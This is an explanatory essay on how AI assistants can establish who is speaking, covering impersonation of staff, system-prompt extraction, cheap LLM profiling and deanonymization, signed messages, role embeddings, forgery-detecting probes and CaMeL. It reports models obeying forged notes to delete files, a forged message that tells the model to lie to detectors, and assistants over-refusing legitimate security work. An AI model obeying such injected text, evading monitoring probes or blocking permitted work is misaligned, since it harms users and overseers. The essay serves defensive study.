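An order not to reveal the instructions lowered the average score by only 6%, and detailed warnings lowered it by 18%. The scores are hard to translate into everyday terms because instructions for different assistants have much in common, so even a vague description would probably score well above zero. Still, they show that outsiders can usually recover the gist of the instructions and that ordering the model to keep them secret makes little difference.

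Results were similar for products in actual use. Five of them, including the coding agents from Google and OpenAI and the search assistant Perplexity, scored 0.70 on average. Claude Code disclosed all 6,973 tokens of its instructions. The models in these tests are now several versions old, and newer ones may disclose less. But a newer model doesn't help if the instructions are already circulating, unless the developer rewrites them.

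An exact quotation is therefore better evidence than a paraphrase if the developer has not published the text. The Larkspur user quoted the instructions word for word, and most of the 41 models would not have revealed enough to make that possible. But an outsider needs to get the wording only once. One conversation in which a model reveals it, a forwarded screenshot or a former contractor's notes can supply every later impostor, and each attempt then takes almost no effort. A password placed in the instructions would have the same weakness.

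The Larkspur assistant could have revealed the information in an earlier conversation, and it usually has no record of past conversations. It would then be like a bank clerk who told callers a customer's maiden name and later accepted the name as proof of identity.

Zheng and colleagues studied instructions, and nobody appears to have measured how easily outsiders can find project names, staff lists or office gossip. A project name that appears in the instructions can leak with them. One that exists only in internal email is harder to get, and knowing it may be fairly good evidence of identity while it stays that way, but a company has no reliable way to tell when that changes.

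### Profiles for a few dollars

Criminals gathered facts about their targets long before they had language models. *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) lists eight documented campaigns that began with social media. The group Scattered Spider, for example, studied employees' roles and connections before phoning IT help desks. The companies it breached this way include the casino companies MGM and Caesars. These attacks are close to the Larkspur case, but with a human employee in place of the assistant.

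Such research used to take a person's time for each target, and language models reduce that time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that starts with someone's name and employer or university and searches the public web. They tested it on 30 consenting first authors from a computer science conference and checked every fact by hand. Human experts did the same task for comparison.

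| Who searched | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

Chen and colleagues advertise a profile with over 90% accuracy in under ten minutes for less than $3. Only the GPT-4o version meets both the time and accuracy figures, and it refused 30% of the requests, compared with about 3% for the other two versions in the table. The human experts made no errors, which matters if a single wrong answer ends the attempt. But an impostor who can choose which facts to mention, as the Larkspur user did, would benefit more from a long list that is mostly right.

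Without web access, the models had almost no information about these people, so the facts came from search rather than training. The sample was a deliberate worst case, because researchers have personal pages, publication lists and university profiles, while most people have much less about them online. But engineers who work on AI systems resemble this sample more than they resemble the general public, and the models tested are old by the standards of December 2026.

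Other recent experiments had similar results. Casoria and Romano report that their system compiled profiles of real participants from their public social media data at negligible cost. It scored 97.3% for extracting stated facts, on a scale that penalizes both errors and omissions. Its inferences about things the participants had never stated averaged 4.73 out of 5 for accuracy. A survey, *LLM agents security duality* (2026), describes a 2025 experiment in which agents collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy and phone numbers with 71.4%.

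Employees sometimes discuss their work under a pseudonym, which protects their identity less than it used to. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose accounts linked to their real names, removed the identifying details, and had an agent try to identify them. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per user. These users had never tried to hide their identities, so the agent would probably identify a smaller share of people who do.

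Lermen and colleagues stress that the agent used the same clues a skilled investigator would. But the agent cost less, so in the attacker's condition, C fell while p and G stayed the same. This made it worth spending a few dollars on targets who had never been worth an afternoon of an investigator's time. Three dollars is less than 1% of the $377 that the tax fraud yielded per target. The comparison is limited because some answers in the tax case came from stolen records that a search of the public web would not find.

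These studies measure how easily facts about people can be found. None of them had an agent search for the internal details of a company's AI system, or gave what an agent found to a model that was deciding whom to trust. No experiment has settled whether insider details sway a model at all.

### Do several weak facts make strong proof?

Asking for more facts can strengthen a knowledge check. One fact may be easy to find, but few outsiders will know five if the facts are independent, meaning that an outsider who knows one is no more likely than any other outsider to know the next. The likelihood ratios then multiply.

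In Google's data, users recalled their city of birth 79% of the time, and an attacker with ten guesses would get it 6.9% of the time. For the father's middle name, the figures were 74% and 14.6%. Bursztein and Caron estimated that owners would get both right 59% of the time and an attacker 1%. Dividing the owner's rate by the attacker's gives likelihood ratios of about 11 and 5 for the separate questions and nearly 60 for both together.

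The 1% is 6.9% multiplied by 14.6%; Google never asked two questions together. The product is right only for an attacker who guesses each answer blindly. An attacker who has found the victim's family tree on a genealogy site has both answers.

Suppose a check requires five facts, each known to 90% of insiders and 10% of outsiders, and one speaker in 1,000 is an insider. If the facts are independent, 59% of insiders know all five (0.9⁵), as does one outsider in 100,000 (0.1⁵). A speaker who knows all five therefore has a 98% probability of being an insider.

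If one leaked document contains all five facts and 1% of outsiders have read it, then at least 1% of outsiders know the whole set, even if each single fact is as rare among them as before. The likelihood ratio falls from about 59,000 to 59, and the probability from 98% to 6%. Doubling the number of facts would lower the probability further, to about 3%, if the document contains those too, because only 35% of insiders would know all ten, while the document's readers would still know them all.

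The IRS check resembled the second case. Visitors had to give five pieces of information and then answer further questions, but the watchdog classed the whole process as a single factor because every step tested what the visitor knew. A credit reporting agency generated the questions, according to Nextgov's *After Transcript Hack, IRS Still Evaluates Stronger Sign-On Measures* (2015), so a thief with a victim's credit file would have had many of the answers in one place. The second step stopped only 18% of the attempts that got past the first.

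Combining facts can still help if they come from places that no single leak or search covers, and if the person checking chooses the questions. For example, an office manager can ask a caller what the two of them discussed at lunch yesterday, which no document records. But facts in different places are no longer independent once one search collects them all. The Gemini version of Chen's agent drew on about 13 web addresses per person and combined what it found in a single run. Details scattered across a staff page, a conference program and an old forum post used to be laborious to assemble, but an agent can now assemble them for the price of a coffee.

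If the provider's instructions mention the project name and the software version, a single leaked page would supply the project name, the two quoted sentences and the version numbers in the Larkspur message. It wouldn't supply the engineer's tone, but any language model can imitate that. The assistant should therefore give the whole message about as much weight as a single piece of evidence that the sender has seen that page.

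## What can prove authority instead?

In the Larkspur case, the provider can make employees sign in and let ordinary software decide who gets the discount table, so that access doesn't depend on the message's contents or the model's impression of the user. Developers can also mark the source of text more clearly inside the model, monitor the model for signs that it has mistaken one source for another, or limit what any speaker can obtain.

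| Approach | What it establishes | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check identity outside the model | Which account or key a request comes from | Accounts, key management, delays | Someone steals the account, or tricks its rightful holder |
| Mark sources inside the model | Which channel a piece of text came through | Retraining or redesign by the model's maker | The model gives the mark too little weight |
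| Detect a mistaken source | That the model has probably misread where text came from | Access to the model's internal activity; false alarms | The attack does not rely on a false source |
| Limit what a speaker can unlock | Nothing about the speaker | Less automation; rules that someone has to write | The harm falls within the limits |

### Checking identity outside the model

Suppose the provider lets its assistant serve staff as well as customers. A request for the discount table could then go through these steps:

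1. The employee signs in with a passkey, a cryptographic key stored on a phone or laptop. The server sends a random number, and the device signs it with a private key that never leaves the device. The server checks the result against a public key that it stored when the employee registered.
2. The server links the chat session to the employee's account number, which stays the same even if the employee changes their display name.
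3. The employee asks for the table in ordinary words. The model responds with a tool call that names the document and does not mention who wants it.
4. A program outside the model takes the account number from the session and looks up that account's rights in the staff directory.
5. If the account belongs to a team that may see the table, the program sends the table to the model, which passes it on. Otherwise the program refuses.

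The sign-in is authentication, and the directory lookup is authorization. The Larkspur user might still convince the model that they are an engineer, and the model might make the same tool call for them. But the program would reject the call, because no staff account is linked to that session. The model also can't leak the table to a stranger, because the table never enters their conversation.

The account number has to come from the software, not from the name on the screen. The agent Ash could identify its owner only by name, and a researcher took over the agent by impersonating that owner.

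A passkey also protects against phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into typing their password. The device uses the key only on the site where its owner registered it, and the owner has no secret to type. Mitchell (2026) reports in *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users* that OpenAI now requires hardware-backed passkeys for certain accounts because of the rising risk of phishing.

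Account recovery remains a weak point. An employee who loses a phone has to register a new key, and if the help desk identifies callers by their start date and their manager's name, an impostor who knows both can register a key and gain the employee's access.

### Signed text

An agent also reads text that arrives without a login, such as its own stored notes or messages from other agents. Software can protect this text with a tag computed from the message m and a secret key k:

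tag = HMAC(k, m)

HMAC is a standard function for this purpose. A program that holds the key recomputes the tag and checks that it matches. If anyone changes a single character of the message, the tag no longer matches. Someone who reads a thousand tagged messages still can't work out the key or produce a valid tag for a new message. They could resend an old message, so the program also gives each message a number that it accepts only once.

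In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) built checks of this kind around an agent that can delete files. One program dropped any note with a missing or wrong tag before the model could read it. Another program controlled deletions. It issued a token for a particular folder, never showed the token to the model, and compared that folder with the path in each deletion the model requested.

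Leong ran 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 750 of them, the note was forged, altered, reused or unsigned, and the program rejected it every time. In the other 600, the models tried 83 times to delete something outside the permitted folder, and none of the attempts succeeded. A simpler check would have allowed 34 of them, because their paths looked correct but went through a link that led out of the folder.

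Leong describes this as a test of whether the code works. The test does not show how well the code would withstand an attacker who studied it, stole the key or obtained a token. But a correct program rejects a wrong tag every time, and models were far less dependable. In an earlier test, three OpenAI models with a forged note in their context attempted a forbidden deletion in 99% to 100% of runs, and the outside check blocked every attempt. Claude Haiku 4.5 never attempted the deletion.

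A valid tag shows that someone with the key approved the text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the signer wrote the text or had the right to give the order. If a trusted program signs every web page it saves, it will also sign any attacker's instructions on those pages. Leong also tested a misled agent whose software already held a valid token, and the agent deleted files within the permitted folder in 31 of 42 trials. The program could confirm that the agent was allowed to delete those files, but not that anyone wanted them deleted.

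The checks must also cover every channel, because signing an agent's memory doesn't protect it from a false order in a tool's output. But strict coverage can block legitimate work. In a separate test of 4,500 runs, the strictest setting reduced successful attacks from 18.5% to zero, but it also blocked every harmless request for a privileged action that came from a user or a tool.

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic and Google already attach a signature to a model's reasoning in their commercial services. When an application sends the reasoning back in a later request, the company's servers can confirm that the model produced it. Gemini 3 Pro rejects a request that lacks a required signature. These checks prevent anyone from putting invented text in the place reserved for reasoning. They would not prevent the forgeries that Ye and colleagues tested, which were in ordinary user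 messages and only sounded like reasoning.

Other proposals extend signing to the instructions that agents write for one another. In *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026), each new prompt carries a signature and a link to the prompt it came from, and it can add restrictions but never remove them. If R(P) is the set of actions that prompt P permits, then

R(child) ⊆ R(parent)

at every step. A user who asks for a summary of their mailbox has not permitted deletions, so no subagent further down the chain can delete anything, however convincing its reasons. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose a signed, time-limited delegation that ties each agent to a responsible person.

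### Confirmation through a known channel

For a rare, high-stakes action, the software can ask the account's owner to confirm it through a channel registered earlier. For example, if a supplier's bill shows a new bank account, the payer can call the phone number already on file, not the one printed on the bill. The confirmation request should state the exact action, including the amount and destination of any payment. An owner who is asked only whether everything is in order could approve something they never saw.

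Confirmation through a registered channel shows that someone who controls the channel agreed to the action. It fails if the impostor controls that channel too. Doug and Mira took that risk when they messaged their owner's Discord account to ask whether a thief had taken it over. They needed a channel that the supposed thief did not control, such as a phone.

Confirmation takes time and attention. An agent that asks about every step saves its owner little work, and people who approve fifty requests a day may stop reading them. Confirmation is therefore better suited to changing bank details or deleting an archive than to requests for a table that staff consult every hour.

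### Why a secret phrase in the prompt is weak

A developer could put a password in the system prompt and tell the model to trust anyone who enters it. The model would then have to keep the password secret, compare it with what the user typed and enforce the result, and it does none of these reliably.

The model may reveal the password along with the rest of its instructions, and anyone who sees it once can reuse it. With a signature, the secret key stays outside the conversation, and each tag is valid for only one message.

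The model may also accept the wrong password. An ordinary program compares two strings character by character, while a language model produces a likely continuation of the text. A user might give a password that is nearly right, claim that it changed yesterday, or write a passage in which the model appears to have already accepted it. If a model wrongly accepts 1% of bad attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting in (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). *Prompt Fencing* (2025), a proposal for signed prompt segments, therefore has a separate gateway verify every signature, and the model does no cryptography.

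Replacing the password with a signed token does not help if the model still makes the decision. Leong put such a token in the system prompt and told the model that risky actions required it, but calls this advisory because the model can ignore it. The protection came from a separate program that checked for a token before carrying out the action.

If a developer must use a password, ordinary software should ask for it and check it before the model receives anything. The password then never appears in the prompt, and the software can limit the number of attempts. But a password shared by a team does not show which member is asking.

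### A reserved phrase for honest statements

Developers have a related problem when they want a model to believe them. They routinely test models with false scenarios, so a model that receives a sincere offer or an important fact has reason to suspect another test. It also can't easily distinguish its developer from a user pretending to be the developer.

Lukas Finnveden proposed in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* that a company choose a string of text and commit to being honest with its models whenever that string is present. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns the idea into a sample policy for a fictional company. The company would promise never to intentionally deceive a model in statements placed between a pair of "honesty tags".

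The policy has two exceptions. False statements may appear between the tags in a model's pretraining data, so that the model can learn from real discussions of the policy. The company may also test some models on false tagged statements if it can't keep outsiders from sending the tags, but it must first train those models not to rely on the tags.

Only designated administrators could use the tags. The company would filter them out of everything that outside users and internal tools send to the model, log every known use, and have a compliance officer review the log each quarter. Administrators would use the tags rarely, because if they tagged every sincere message, a model could conclude that any message without tags was probably false.

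In the LessWrong discussion of *Being honest with AIs*, a commenter objected that one person abusing the string would ruin it, and that many people would try. Finnveden answered that companies can filter the string out of ordinary users' requests. The tags would then be protected by control over who can send them rather than by secrecy, much like the special tokens that mark a speaker's turn. Forethought leaves open whether to publish the tags. Publishing them would give models more evidence that the policy is real, but would also help people trying to get past the filter.

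Imitations are a more serious problem. Forethought wants companies to train models to distinguish the real tags from similar strings, and suggests that a dedicated special token might help. But Edelman and colleagues found that models often accept imitations of special tokens typed as ordinary text. An outsider might therefore not need to get the real tags past the filter, which would have to catch every string a model might mistake for them. That is harder than catching one exact string.

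Even genuine tags would show only that the company has promised to be truthful, not that it keeps its promises. They also would not give the speaker any right to issue orders.

### Making the source clearer inside the model

A login cannot stop an agent from mistaking text on a web page for its user's instructions, because the user may be signed in when the agent opens the page. One response is to change how the model receives text so that it can more easily tell where the text came from.

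In an ordinary chat template, only the markers at the edges of a message show its role. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before any other processing. A role embedding adds a second list that depends only on the source:

x = E(token) + R(role)

Here E(token) represents the word and R(role) represents the channel it came through. Every word in a web page would then carry the tool role, including words that imitate a user's turn. The application sets R, so an attacker can choose the token but not the role.

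Edelman and colleagues describe two related designs. One leaves gaps in the position numbers between messages, so the model can detect where each message begins and ends. The other puts different roles into separate streams instead of joining them into one sequence. Edelman and colleagues report that all these designs made models more resistant to prompt injection, but nobody had tested them against imitation markers.

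Developers can also keep the existing format and train the model on examples in which labels and content disagree. This requires no new architecture, but Edelman's experiments on Qwen3.5-27B showed that a model can learn to resist one kind of forgery and remain fully exposed to another. In either case, only someone who can train the model can make the change, so a company that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic has to wait for the maker to do it.

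A clearer label also does not guarantee that the model will use it. Leong trained probes on four open models, and the probes identified the labeled source of text with 97.5% to 100% accuracy. They did almost as well on the models' earliest layers, so they were probably detecting the format rather than any judgment about trust. Leong's experiments do not show whether this information affected the models' behavior. Role embeddings would make the source information available at every word, but training would still have to make the model act on it.

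*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that correct labels help only if the surrounding software keeps a record of where text came from when passing it between agents, memory and scheduled tasks.

None of this would identify the Larkspur user. The message came from the user, so a perfect role embedding would mark every word of it correctly but would not show whether the user works for the provider.

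### Detecting a mistaken source

The software that runs a model always has access to the label it gave each message. If it could also detect which source the model perceived, it could raise an alarm whenever that source didn't match the label.

Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model, by quoting part of an earlier message and having the user ask, in effect, whether the user had sent it. On 1,000 conversations with successful forgeries and 1,000 clean ones, the answers from both Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B exposed every forgery, with no false alarms. When the team added a line to each forgery telling the model to attribute everything to a tool if asked, detection fell to 0% with Gemma and 25% with Qwen. Asking about every message would also require a lot of extra computation.

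The team then trained linear probes. Ye and colleagues had trained theirs on single passages of web text, but Edelman and colleagues used whole conversations with the correct markers and random tokens in every message. Because the messages were gibberish, their style and meaning could not reveal the role. A probe could learn to separate tool messages from the rest only by using what the model had derived from the structure.

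Each probe was trained on about 87,000 such conversations and read the activity of all the model's layers. It scored every token in a tool message for how strongly the model seemed to treat that token as something other than tool output. The highest token score became the message's score, so an attacker could not hide a forged command by surrounding it with harmless text.

| Conversations | Gemma: asking the model | Gemma: probe | Qwen: asking the model | Qwen: probe |
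|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% flagged | 0% flagged | 0% flagged | 0% flagged |
| With a forged user message | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With a forgery that also tells the model to lie about it | 0% | 100% | 25% | 100% |

A broader test included other forgeries, from pure imitation of a user's style to complete imitation of the markers. It counted only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts. For both models, the probes could catch more than 99% of these attacks with no false alarms. They outperformed both the best of more than 100 versions built with Ye's method and probes that the team had trained on actual injections.

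Surprisingly, training on gibberish worked better than training on attacks. It probably matters that a detector trained on attacks learns what those attacks look like, while the role probe tests for the model's mistake, which may be similar across attacks that look quite different.

The test data included 2,156 clean runs, a small number for a system that would check every web page and email an agent reads. For the table above, the team set the alarm threshold to allow one false alarm in 1,000. If one in 10,000 tool outputs contained a forgery, a million outputs would include 100 forgeries and produce about 1,000 false alarms. Even if the probe caught every forgery, only about 9% of its alarms would be real. That rate is acceptable if an alarm makes the agent ask its user a question, but not if an alarm shuts the agent down.

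Probes add little computation, but they need access to hidden states, so the companies that run closed models would have to install them. Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic already uses linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5. An attacker who could test messages against a probe might also find one that misled both the probe and the model. The forgery that told the model to lie did not test this, because it targeted the model's answers rather than the probe.

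The team acknowledges that its probes cannot detect injections that do not imitate another role. If a model recognizes that a command came from a web page and obeys it anyway, the probes have no mismatch to detect. The same is true when a user poses as an employee, because the text is labeled as a user's and the model perceives it as a user's.

### Limiting what any speaker can unlock

Least privilege is the rule that each person or program should have only the rights its task requires. In the Larkspur case, the provider can apply it by withholding the discount table from the public assistant and giving it to a separate assistant on the internal network, behind the staff login. The public assistant then cannot disclose the table, even if it mistakes a user for staff.

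As described earlier, an attack is worthwhile when C < p × G. Authentication raises the attacker's cost C and lowers the chance of success p. Least privilege lowers the gain G, even if every other defense fails. However, the limits have to match the possible harm. The shopkeeping agent in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom went into debt despite a cap on each purchase.

An agent that reads and sends email needs both rights for its ordinary work, so neither can be removed. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a 2025 design, deals with this by separating instructions from data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts values such as a name or a date, but it has no tools and cannot give the privileged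 model instructions. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the notes from Tuesday's meeting to the person who requested them. The plan has three steps: find the notes, extract the person's address, and send the notes there. An attacker has added a line to the notes that gives the attacker's address as the requester's. The quarantined model may then return the attacker's address, but it can't add a step such as forwarding the whole mailbox.

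Separating the two models is not enough, because the agent could still send the notes to the wrong address. CaMeL attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before the agent sends the notes, the interpreter checks whether the recipient is allowed to read them. If only the people at the meeting may read them, the interpreter blocks an email to anyone else, without having to detect that the added line is an attack.

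*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks, and that agents did their real tasks about as well as before. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares it with a sandbox, which limits the programs and networks an agent can use. A sandbox that permits email would also permit a plausible email containing stolen data, whereas CaMeL examines the data in each message. CaMeL also works without changes to the underlying model, so a company can use it with a model it rents.

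Someone has to write the rules about who may read what, and a rule that is too loose will let an attack through. The interpreter also can't verify that an extracted value is true, so a false sales figure planted in a document can end up in a summary even when that summary goes only to people allowed to read it.

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, which is its most important limitation for establishing who is speaking. If an impostor types in the user's channel, the privileged model will write a plan for the impostor, and the interpreter will carry it out within the user's permissions. CaMeL protects users from the documents their agents read, but it still needs a login to establish who the user is.

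### Experts who cannot prove who they are

These checks work when an organization already has records of its users. They do little for a stranger with a legitimate need, such as the nurse who asks about a maximum dose or a programmer who wants to know whether a published attack would work on their own website. If the model distrusts everyone who can't prove their profession, these people get worse answers.

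In the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, the 2024 models refused 12.2% of requests overall, but 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware. Both were among the most urgent tasks. They point out that attackers can switch to a model without such safeguards, while defenders in a company usually can't. Refusals may hinder an autonomous agent more than a person, because the agent may not rephrase a refused request.

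Newer models have drawn similar complaints. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Сизов's *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, IBM security researcher Valentina Palmiotti said that the model refused even to read a blog post related to security. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the restrictions. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a product engineer, describes how the safeguards stopped Claude Code after it found a flaw in the engineer's own product that needed a one-line fix.

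These individual complaints do not show how often this happens. But *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), a comparison of methods for protecting models, also found that very cautious defenses often refused safe requests. The method that refused the fewest safe requests gave less protection. Results varied so much between models that knowing which defense was used was not enough to predict well how many honest users it would turn away.

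A suspicious model can also miss the attacks its suspicion is meant to catch. Leong gave GPT-5.5 several versions of an instruction to delete files. The model never carried out the version that used dramatic language about overrides and system authority. It carried out a version phrased as a calm request for routine maintenance, which claimed no authority, in 84% of 150 trials. The model had apparently learned to distrust a style of writing, so it would refuse a defender who used alarming words but follow an attacker who avoided them.

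Verified-access programs are meant to let experts prove their authority outside the conversation. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had three tiers as of December 2026.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can get it | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
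| Red Team | Authorized attacks on systems to test them | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, after a review with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization supplies its registration number and describes its security work. A testing firm applying for the Red Team tier needs evidence such as a recognized accreditation or credit for a recently discovered flaw. Anthropic wants links to registries and certificate issuers that it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The applicant can easily produce those, just as the Larkspur user could produce a quotation.

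Approval applies to an account or a workspace, so a user does not have to persuade the model in each conversation. The login must also be strong, because anyone who stole an account would get its approval too. From December 15, 2026, even the Defense tier will require multi-factor login that resists phishing, and it will no longer accept API keys, the long passwords that programs use to connect to a service.

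Verification establishes who someone is and what work they do, but not what they intend. Anthropic therefore prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, and requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. OpenAI's similar program, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, still requires verified users to follow the company's usage policies, which prohibit stealing data and unauthorized testing.

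Under the earlier rule for stated professions, a model should give a full answer when p / (1 − p) is greater than H / B, where p is the share of claimants who are honest. If verification raises p from 95% to 99.9%, the left side rises from 19 to 999, so the model can give answers about 50 times as risky for the same benefit. These percentages are made up, and no published figures show how much verification raises p.

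The program also has drawbacks. techtipsy objects to handing over a passport, losing control over stored data and waiting several days for permission to protect a product that is plainly their own. They add that criminals need no approval, because they can use open models with the safeguards removed. That argument is weaker if the restricted model is much better at finding flaws, since criminals would then be using a less capable tool. But that advantage would not justify blocking a one-line fix. Anthropic says that ordinary secure development does not require verification, so by its own account the engineer should not have needed to apply. It also warns that approved users may still find permitted work blocked.

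Some experts will not qualify. Individuals can apply only for the Defense tier. A smaller testing firm without a recognized accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, lists further reasons for refusal, including the legal environment in which an organization operates and the risk that a government could force it to share its access. An honest researcher who meets every professional standard could therefore be refused because of the country they work in.

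A similar program could work for nurses, because many countries keep public registers of them. A hospital could also verify its own staff and pass their status to the model through the system prompt, much as the provider's software does for the provider's employees. But a nurse on a night shift with one question about a dose cannot wait two days for approval, so the model still has to decide how much to tell someone it cannot identify.
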